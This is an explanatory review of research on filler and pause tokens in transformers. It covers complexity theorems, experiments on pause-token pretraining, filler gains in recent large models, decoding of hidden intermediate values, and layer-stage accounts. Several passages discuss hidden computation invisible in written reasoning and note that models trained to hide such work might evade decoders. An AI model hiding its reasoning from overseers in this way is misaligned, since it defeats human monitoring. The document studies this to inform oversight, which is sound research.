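The written reasoning that worked listed the pairs in a fixed order, each with its matching third item if there was one and its sum if not. Each entry depends only on the original list, so a model can compute all of them at once. Training on these examples teaches the model what to compute at each position, and it can probably do much the same computation when the position holds a dot instead.

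Another kind of written reasoning checked the first digit of three items and continued to the other digits only if the first ones added up to zero, so later steps depended on earlier results. After training on this kind, the models failed to use filler in eight of nine runs. The model in the remaining run scored over 95%, but it still scored 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it hardly needed them.

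Pfau and colleagues argue that models without filler fail on long lists because they lack expressive power, meaning that no choice of weights would solve the problem. Their experiments don't establish this, because training may fail to find suitable weights even if they exist. Pfau and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanford and colleagues which suggests that a transformer with ten million parameters could solve 3SUM for lists of up to 10,000 items, but consider that estimate unrealistic.

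### The class TC⁰

The theory of filler tokens concerns what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights. It compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input length *n* grows, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*⁵. The gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, and can test whether the number of 1s among their inputs exceeds a threshold.

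Parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰. For five bits, five threshold gates can test whether there are at least one, two, three, four and five 1s. If the string has three 1s, the gates output 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Alternately adding and subtracting these outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means odd. A longer string needs more gates but no more layers. The smaller class AC⁰, which has the same limits on size and depth but no threshold gates, doesn't include parity.

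An ordinary transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens doesn't change this. For example, if a circuit with *m*³ gates can simulate a transformer on *m* tokens, then adding *n*² filler tokens to an input of *n* tokens raises the number of gates to about *n*⁶. That is still polynomial in *n*, and the circuit has the same number of layers. Some problems, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected, are probably outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are, no polynomial number of filler tokens will let the transformer solve them, but enough written reasoning can.

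Dots may still let transformers solve more of the problems in TC⁰. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that attention compares every position with every other, so its parallel work grows as *n*². Some problems in TC⁰ may require *n*³ or *n*¹⁰ operations, and extra positions provide room for them.

### Theorems about padding

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves that with enough filler, transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in TC⁰. The proof relies on describing each of these problems with a logical formula. The formula for 3SUM, for example, is true when there are positions *h*, *i* and *j* whose numbers add up to zero. For an input of length *n*, a formula with *k* variables needs *n*ᵏ filler tokens, one for every way of assigning positions to the variables.

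For the list of five numbers, that makes 5³ = 125 filler tokens. Each one looks up its three numbers and stores whether they add up to zero. To check whether any choice of the third position works, a token attends equally to the five tokens that share its first two positions and averages their results. If one of the five is true, the average is 0.2, which is above the threshold of 1/(2*n*), or 0.1 here, so the token records a success. The model then repeats this for the other two variables. The number of layers depends on the formula, not the length of the list. The method with ten dots needs far fewer filler tokens because attention searches the list for the third number directly.

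The theorem assumes that attention goes only to the positions with the highest score, in equal shares if there is a tie. Real softmax attention can imitate this only up to some input length. The theorem also assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that the model can select parts of a vector before normalizing it. It covers only the "uniform" version of TC⁰, in which one simple rule generates the circuits for all lengths.

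*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, by London and Kanade, proves similar results for softmax attention. In their construction, each pause token represents a gate or a wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates. The first copies values along the wires, and the second computes each gate's output. The positional encodings contain the circuit's wiring diagram, so they must be designed for each problem. Vector length grows logarithmically with input length.

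The results depend on how many bits each number has. If that count stays fixed as the input grows, transformers with a polynomial number of pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰. Without pause tokens, they can solve only some of these problems, because circuits whose size grows as one particular power of the input length can simulate all such transformers, and some problems in AC⁰ require larger circuits. The proof of this gap allows a different model for each input length. When one simple procedure must generate the models for all lengths, London and Kanade prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers, and only with more than a polynomial number of pauses.

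If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, models with pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, but nobody has proved that models without them can't solve all of those problems too. Such a proof would need to show that some problem in TC⁰ requires very large circuits, and mathematicians can't yet prove strong enough lower bounds. The word "strictly" in the paper's title therefore applies only to fixed precision.

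Svete and colleagues found that these results don't depend much on the details of the model. With polynomial padding, the models reach AC⁰ with fixed precision and TC⁰ with growing precision, for both softmax and idealized attention. The length of the vectors makes no difference, as long as each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. Running the layers repeatedly makes the models more powerful, but increasing the precision faster than the logarithm of the input length does not.

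These theorems don't show that filler is practical. For a 100-token question, *n*² filler tokens would be 10,000 dots, and *n*³ would be a million. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

### A test of parity

London and Kanade therefore trained two-layer models to compute parity for strings of 20 to 300 bits. When trained only on the final answer, every model stayed at chance at every length, with or without pause tokens. They then added hints, as Pfau and colleagues had done with written reasoning. At each pause token, the model learned to predict the output of one of the threshold gates described above.

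With these hints and one pause token for each bit, the models could learn parity. Models with a causal mask and no pauses dropped to chance accuracy by 100 bits. Those without a causal mask were almost perfect up to 200 bits, but the models with pauses did even better.

The comparison between the two models with causal masks is not quite fair, because they received different hints. Without pause tokens, only the last position can see the whole string, so threshold hints would have been impossible at earlier positions. London and Kanade instead used the parity of the bits so far, which may be harder to learn in two layers. The models without a causal mask had the same threshold hints as those with pauses, which makes that comparison fairer. It suggests that the pauses provide more than a view of the whole string.

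The need for such hints affects how worrying filler tokens are for AI safety. Pfau and colleagues warn that language models could carry out "unauditable, hidden computations" at tokens whose text reveals nothing about them. London and Kanade consider the risk limited, because pauses help only with parallel problems, and most reasoning in training data proceeds step by step. Their argument is sensible for what models learn by default, but it is less reassuring if a developer deliberately trains a model to use filler.

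### Pause tokens in language models

Goyal and colleagues tested whether pauses help with ordinary language tasks, without hints about what to compute. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. In one version, they inserted pause tokens at random places, making up 10% of the text, and the model did not have to predict them. They then fine-tuned the models on each task with 0, 10 or 50 pauses after the question.

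The table gives the larger model's scores in percent, using the better of the results with 10 and 50 pauses. Higher is better, but the metric varies by task.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
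| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of nine tasks. The gains on SQuAD and CommonSenseQA are far larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs, but the one-point gain on GSM8K is not, because the standard deviation on that task was 0.5 points without pauses and 0.9 with them. The results also slightly favor the models with pauses because they use the better of two pause counts.

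Goyal and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much performance varies between pretraining runs. This matters most for SQuAD, where the gain of nearly 20 points disappeared in the smaller model, although that model still improved on six tasks. They suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to use the extra positions. They also argue that pauses use computation efficiently, because adding ten after a 100-token prompt takes about as much computation as adding two layers, which they would not expect to produce such a large gain. They did not test this by training a model with two extra layers.

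These results show that the larger model performs better with pauses, but they don't show what it stores at them. A model trained with pauses in both stages performed much worse when Goyal and colleagues removed all of them at inference. The pauses may have held information about the question, or the model may only have come to depend on a constant signal there, as models do with attention sinks.

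Moving the pauses to the front of the question doesn't settle this either. The model still scored 44.0% on SQuAD and 34.5% on CommonSenseQA, better than with no pauses. But it attends to the question in both directions during these tasks, so pauses at the front can still collect information from the question. A better test would be to run the model on two questions and swap the keys and values at their pauses.

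Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave small and inconsistent gains, and lowered the scores on GSM8K and Web Questions. Adding 10 or 50 ordinary periods to a model with no pause training gave no gain, which matches the result of Lanham and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computations, so it can't make full use of a delay later. Pretraining with pauses takes a lot of compute, so they considered it most urgent to find a way to make delays help ordinary pretrained models.

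## Filler tokens in large pretrained models

Some recent language models benefit from filler without any known training to use it. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with and without filler on common benchmarks, which agreed with the null result from 2023. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported that newer models answering without written reasoning solve more mathematics problems when filler or extra copies of the problem come before the answer. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), he measured the effect on questions that chain facts together.

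### Chains of two or three facts

One such question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt calls this a two-hop question, because the model has to find the age before it can find the element. The models had to answer immediately, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300.

| | No filler | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|
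| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Opus 4 did little better than that on three-hop questions, with or without filler, but the other gains were large. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

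The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain, because users can't turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface showing it, which would inflate its scores. This problem doesn't affect the results for Opus 4.

Filler helps here even though it can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps. The chain may already fit within the model's layers, and the model may fail because it finds the first fact too late, with too few layers left to look up the second. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) that supports this explanation. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to work with, corrected up to 66% of wrong two-hop answers. Filler might help in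 a similar way if some of the extra positions find the first fact earlier, though Greenblatt's experiments don't test this.

### Repeating the question

Greenblatt found that repeating the question several times works about as well as filler. This suggests that the models benefit from more positions after the question, whatever tokens fill them. However, repetition could also help in ways that filler can't.

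Because of the causal mask, a model processes the word "element" in the Tesla question before it reaches the age it needs. If the question is repeated, every word in the second copy can attend to the whole question. The tokens in a counting sequence can also do this, but they don't repeat the question's words in order.

Extra copies of the question can also make up for missing examples. With no worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% on questions that ask for the sum of two facts, and 84.7% when Greenblatt repeated the question five times. With ten worked examples and five copies, it scored 85.7%. Greenblatt doesn't know why copies can replace examples. Copies may make the task clearer as well as giving the model more room to compute, so similar gains from copies and filler don't prove that both work the same way.

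In another test, he put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so Opus 4.5 only had to look up each entry. With repeats, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The number of hops alone therefore doesn't explain the failures on four-hop questions. Recalling each fact from memory probably takes more layers than finding it in a table.

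### Differences between models and kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the ten models that the researchers could reliably prevent from writing out their reasoning.

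| | Arithmetic | with filler | Multiplication | with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
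| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With 1,000 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so changes of two or three points may well be chance. The gains for Opus 4.5 are much too large to be chance. On arithmetic, only the three closed models in the table clearly improved. This may be partly because a model needs some basic ability at a task before filler can help, and most of the open models did badly at arithmetic even without filler. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 started slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still didn't improve.

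The largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues measured is probably misleading. Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score rose from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, but the researchers discarded the roughly 90% of replies in which it wrote out its reasoning, so the remaining problems were probably easier than average. This bias can be large. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% when they discarded replies with written reasoning, but 57% to 58% when they prevented the model from writing it. GPT-5.5, the best of the 13 models, solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without filler, so this task can't show whether filler helps it.

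Where the filler goes also matters. Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.7% when the word "pause" was repeated after the question, but only to 73.4% when the same words came before it. Filler before a question can't attend to it, so we would expect this result if the model works on the problem at the filler positions.

Nearly all of the 17 kinds of filler tested helped Opus 4.5. Counting helped most, while random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication. In Qwen3-235B, digits of pi and random numbers lowered multiplication accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt but raised it with ten. Some of filler's effects are evidently unrelated to hidden computation. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to near zero when the filler was names of animals or fruits, because the model stopped giving short answers in the required format.

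Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler. Fine-tuning it on filler sequences from Opus 4.5 made it better at the task, but it did no better with filler than without. Reinforcement learning on correct answers had a similar result. Over 10,000 trials, the model scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler. Other training methods might still work.

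### Four tasks in open models

Brauer and colleagues studied models whose internal vectors they could inspect. These were mainly DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion. They chose four tasks that each have an intermediate value the model must find on the way to its answer:

- **One-fact addition** asks for a fact plus a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.
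- **Two-fact addition** asks for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon.
- **Letter position** asks for a letter in a name that the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- **Systems of equations** define variables with nonsense names in terms of each other. For example, if bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29?

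The models had to recall facts in the first three tasks, while the equations included all the numbers they needed. For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues used only facts that the model could reliably give when asked directly, so a wrong answer can't be explained simply by the model not knowing the fact.

| | DeepSeek V3 | with filler | Kimi K2 | with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% | 72% | – | – |
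| Two-fact addition | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Letter position | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Systems of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on easier equations than DeepSeek V3, so their equation scores aren't comparable. On two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3's net gain from counting as filler was small, although the filler corrected 135 of 1,500 answers. It must therefore also have made dozens of correct answers wrong.

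Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped by similar amounts. Scrambling the numbers or letters reduced the gain on one-fact addition by about ten points, so an orderly sequence seems to disturb the model less. Accuracy rose with filler length, levelled off and then fell when the filler became very long. As in Opus 4.5, filler before the question didn't help. The effect isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B's accuracy rose only from 43% to 47% on letter position and didn't improve on addition.

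Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to write out its reasoning, also benefited from filler tokens when Brauer and colleagues suppressed that reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations. Accuracy also rose when the model wrote the filler itself. Among the 71% of attempts in which it followed the required format, accuracy on the equations was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25. These tokens re-enter the model at the first layer, as written reasoning does, but a fixed sequence of dots or numbers carries no result from one step to the next.

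### From the question to the filler to the answer

To see how DeepSeek V3 uses the filler, Brauer and colleagues first measured attention from the position that produces the answer. Between 70% and 90% of it goes to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it drops to 3–4% in that layer, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred.

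The filler positions in turn direct 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as information passing from the question to the filler to the answer, instead of directly from question to answer. The attention weights are consistent with this account, but the dots could also be attention sinks that pass no information on.

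They next applied the logit lens at each layer and position, considering only tokens that are numbers. In two-fact addition with ten dots, the first fact shows up most clearly at the start of the filler, the second fact appears later, and the sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. For correct answers, the best single readings were:

| Value | Best position | Layer | How often the top number matches |
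|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | the label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact | a dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | the answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact can be read most clearly at the label in front of the dots. The label comes after the question and its text contains no information about it, so it can serve the same purpose as the dots. The order of the layers also makes sense, because the model needs both facts before it can add them.

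When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still visible, but the sum was not. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, because a reading close to the output mostly shows the answer the model is about to give, which in these cases is wrong. The presence of both facts is stronger evidence, since it makes a failure to recall them unlikely. For questions about capital cities, however, the city's name was harder to find when the model answered wrongly, so it probably failed to recall the name in some of those cases.

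Brauer and colleagues ran these tests on versions of the models with weights stored at lower precision. They repeated the analysis of two-fact addition on a higher-precision version of DeepSeek V3 and found much the same pattern. Each value also appeared at the same layer and position with a different decoder, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a vector would affect later layers.

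### Swapping the filler's contents

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the facts at the filler by copying the filler's KV cache from one question (the donor) to another (the target). For example, the donor might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the target for Euler's age at death plus 93. Mozart died at 35 and Euler at 76, so the correct answers are 128 and 169. If the model relies on a fact stored at the filler, copying the cache should move its answer to the target question towards 128.

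The experiment used 500 pairs of one-fact questions and 100 dots. Before the swap, the donor's answer ranked about 96th among the tokens the model might produce next. Afterwards it ranked about 11th, and the model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases. For 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The swap changed the model's answer in 34.7% of those cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%.

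They tested whether the model uses each fact in two-fact addition at the positions where the logit lens finds it. They used pairs of questions that differed in only one fact, with 50 dots that made 53 positions when the surrounding formatting was included. A position counted as holding a fact if the lens identified it there in more than 15% of examples. The table shows how many places the donor's answer rose when they swapped different sets of positions.

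| Positions swapped | Rise in rank | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| **First fact differs** | | |
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| The 12 that hold the first fact | 65 | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| **Second fact differs** | | |
| All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| The 16 that hold the second fact | 49 | 1.1% |
| The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Twelve positions produce 93% of the full effect for the first fact. The other 41 are a good control because they show that the effect doesn't come simply from disturbing much of the filler. The logit lens seems to find information where the model uses it.

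These swaps are good evidence that the filler holds content specific to the question and that the model uses it. A constant signal, like that of a typical attention sink, could not raise the donor's particular answer so consistently. But the swaps don't show that the answer depends mainly on the filler. The model can still read "Euler" in the question after a swap, which may be why it usually doesn't give the donor's answer. Another possible reason is that it combines vectors from two questions poorly. A rise in the donor answer's rank is also less specific evidence than a full switch to that answer, since filler that encoded only the number's approximate value could raise the donor's answer along with nearby numbers.

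### Gains from filler that can't see the question

Baherwani and colleagues found that filler can improve accuracy even when the model can't use the filler positions to work on the question. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers with no worked examples, counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. In a separate run, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with it and 48.8% with the filler blocked.

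The vectors at the blocked filler can't contain any information about the numbers to multiply. Baherwani and colleagues suggest the filler may help by changing how attention is distributed or where the other tokens are positioned. For example, it might give heads somewhere to put attention they don't need, as a sink does.

Other experiments compared two kinds of filler on a task where Qwen3-235B counts the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped a little. The correct answer was also easier to decode from the filler that helped more. A probe that read the average vector across the filler identified the answer up to 70% of the time for animal names and about 55% for Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing.

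They also patched vectors from the animal filler into a run with Fibonacci filler. Patches in the first 30 of 94 layers recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, which they interpret as a sign that the benefit starts early. But a patch in the lowest layers does little more than replace one set of words with the other, so it should recover the difference whichever layers do the useful computation. The more informative result is that the recovery fell to 40% at layer 60 and disappeared by layer 70. Later positions had probably received the useful information from the filler by then.

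The transplants used a different model and different tasks, so the results from Qwen3-235B don't contradict them. Filler may help in more than one way, even within a single model. Replacing the filler's cached keys and values with averages over many questions would show how much of DeepSeek V3's gain depends on content specific to each question.

### No filler, dots and written reasoning

To solve the example equations, the model starts with 50, doubles it to 100, subtracts 21 to get 79, doubles that to 158 and subtracts 29 to get 129. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see where these values appear in DeepSeek V3 under three conditions, with 500 problems in each.

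| Condition | Where the intermediate values appear |
|---|---|
| No filler | At the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones |
| 25 dots | In the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the filler |
| Written reasoning | Each just before the position where the model writes it |

With dots, the model therefore seems to spread its usual computation across more positions rather than work through one step per dot. This is consistent with dots adding width but not depth. Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison was visual and covered only one task, so it doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms with dots and with written reasoning.

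Filler nearly doubled accuracy on equations, but it should hardly have helped if depth were the main obstacle. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, which is probably enough for the chain. The extra positions may help it pick out the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones, or let it attempt the same chain several times and combine the results.

### Recovering the hidden values without labels

In the experiments above, Brauer and colleagues knew which values to look for. They also built a decoder that needs neither the correct values nor any training. It applies the logit lens to the filler positions in the upper half of the model. It subtracts each token's average score across all the questions, which removes formatting words that score highly every time. It then adds up the scores across layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model guesses the hidden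 values from this list without seeing the original question.

The table shows how often the correct intermediate value was among the top two tokens on the list, and among the top two guesses of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For two-fact addition, both facts had to be among the top two. The scores include only questions the model answered correctly.

| Task and model | Top two tokens | Judge's top two guesses |
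|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

To test whether the judge could succeed by guessing from what it knows about such tasks, Brauer and colleagues gave it a list from a different question. Its accuracy fell to between 0% and about 3%, so it needs information from the particular question.

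Brauer and colleagues ran two further controls on two-fact addition to test what the judge contributes. When they kept only the numbers on the list, the judge's accuracy for DeepSeek V3 was 36.4%, almost the same as reading off the top two. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy was 39.2%. They conclude that the judge selects numbers already on the list instead of producing them itself.

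This is only partly right, because the judge still found both numbers 39.2% of the time when neither was on the list. It could do so by converting element names into atomic numbers. For example, the top token in one list is the Chinese word for boron, which has atomic number 5. But the question contains the element names, so a name at the filler may just be a copy and doesn't show that the model has recalled the number. For this task, the top two tokens are better evidence of hidden computation than the judge's guesses. The equations contain no element names, and the judge adds almost nothing there.

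The decoder also depends on some knowledge of the task. For two-fact addition, the judge is instructed to look for two numbers. All the hidden values are numbers or names that the logit lens can turn into words, but a plan or an intention might not correspond to any short list of tokens. The method also needs access to a model's internal vectors, so outsiders can't use it on closed models like Claude and Gemini. A model's written reasoning can omit work that affects its answer, although on simple tasks like these, people with access to its vectors can recover much of it. Brauer and colleagues did not test models trained to hide such work, which might store it in a form that this decoder can't read.

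## What storage across positions means for accounts of layers as stages

Brauer and colleagues had to name both a layer and a position to say where DeepSeek V3 holds a fact it has recalled. Many descriptions of language models refer only to layers. A stage account divides the forward pass (one run of an input through the model) into a series of jobs, each done by a band of neighboring layers. Such an account may be incomplete or even wrong if models store information at commas or dots and use it many layers later.

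### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that language models predict the next token in four stages:

| Stage | Job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighboring tokens into words and names | Models fail without their first layer, and early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out what words mean in context | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
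| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint, logit-lens predictions become more certain, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common in the last layers |

The proposal grew out of two experiments on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. Lad and colleagues deleted a single layer in one experiment, so every vector passed unchanged to the next layer, and swapped two neighboring layers in the other. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. However, deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some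 models.

These results separate the ends of a model from its middle, but they don't divide the middle into stages. Lad and colleagues used other measurements to do that, some of them weak. One probe predicted whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers but stayed between 50% and 65% throughout, and guessing gives about 50%. The evidence for the last stage is more direct. When they ran a block of five layers from the second half of a model twice, the model's predictions became more certain.

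Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that the stages describe overall trends that individual tokens may not follow. They called the four stages a framework in an earlier abstract, but a hypothesis in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

### The argument from storage

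The findings about commas, sinks and filler suggest an argument against describing a model by layer alone:

1. In a stage account, each band of layers has one job.
2. At the same layer, different positions can do different jobs.
3. Information can stay at one position for many layers before another position reads it.
4. Therefore, a description by layer alone leaves out part of the computation.

The first premise is true only of a strict stage account. Lad and colleagues allow stages to overlap within a layer, so their account is not strict. But many shorter descriptions come close to the strict account, such as the common summary that early layers handle grammar, middle layers handle meaning and late layers choose the next word.

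The second premise is compatible with a layer applying the same weights at every position, because the layer's heads and neurons respond to what each vector contains, and the vectors differ. Register neurons, for example, are very active at a few patches of an image and have little activity at the rest. In the middle layers of many language models, the first token mainly absorbs attention, while the same layers process the text at other positions. When DeepSeek V3 adds two facts, they are easiest to read at neighboring layers but different positions.

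### A number that waits for 14 layers

The best support for the third premise comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". When the requested length was below 11 words, nearly all its sentences were exactly right. The model must therefore keep track of how many words remain.

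To find where the model stores the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in that number. Suppose one prompt asks for 10 words and the other for 14, and the model starts both sentences with the same nine words. The researchers gave the model the prompt asking for 14 words, followed by those nine words. At one token and one layer, they patched in a vector from the prompt asking for 10 words, then checked whether "telescope" became a likely next word.

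In these prompts, the token "-word" always follows the number. Patches at that token began to work at around layer 4 and almost stopped working after layer 18. The target length therefore reaches "-word" by about layer 4, and the model last uses it there at layer 18.

Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from "-word". One attends most strongly to "-word" near the beginning of the sentence the model is writing, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. In a related task, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the keys of these heads represent the target length and the queries represent the current position. For two of the three heads, keys and queries match best when the current position is about equal to the target length.

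A probe might still detect the length at "-word" in layer 40, long after its last use. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that anything left there after layer 18 has no causal role. This is true for this task, but they measured only whether the final word came next, so the information might still affect something else.

The steps at layers 4 and 18 also happen in different forward passes. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of the sentence. By the time it reaches the ninth word, all 80 layers have finished at "-word", and layer 18 retrieves the length from the KV cache. A list of what happens at each successive layer would put the two steps in the right order, but it would not show that they happen at different positions and in different passes.

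In a further experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues found the same kind of storage at delimiters. They gave the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, each enclosed in backticks, and then a third string. The model normally predicts that the third string will be about as long as the others. They replaced the vectors at the closing backticks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at around the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had seen the shorter strings.

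This is unusually good evidence for a delimiter summary, because the model could still have attended to the characters of the original, longer strings in the prompt, but it mostly followed the closing backticks. Random strings are an artificial test, but the three heads also seem to respond in more natural text. A probe built from their output was active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables.

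The study supports the third premise without contradicting Lad and colleagues. Their account of the first stage would predict that the model moves "10" to the neighboring token "-word" in the first few layers, but it leaves out that the model will use the result at a much later position.

### What deleting a layer can miss

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer at every position at once and measured the effect over a large sample of ordinary text. A layer can look dispensable in this test even if some predictions depend on it. Suppose that one prediction in 100 depends on a particular head. Deleting its layer could remove the head's entire function, but this loss would change only 1% of the predictions.

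Deleting layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would be a good test. It would remove all three countdown heads, so the model should become much worse at writing sentences of a given length, even if its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed. Lad and colleagues found much the same pattern on standard benchmarks as on ordinary text, but none of those benchmarks tests counting.

Storage may also help explain why models still work when layers are swapped. If the target length is still in the vector at "-word" after layer 18, swapping layers 18 and 19 would only make the heads read it one layer later. A swap does serious harm when one layer immediately uses what the other wrote. So two layers can do different jobs and still work in either order.

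How much a layer matters also depends on the text. Chauhan and colleagues found that GPT-2's middle layers were the hardest to replace when the model solved logic problems, whereas Lad and colleagues found that they were the easiest to remove. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Chauhan and colleagues had fine-tuned the model and substituted one layer's output for another's. Still, a layer that has little effect on average may be important for a particular task.

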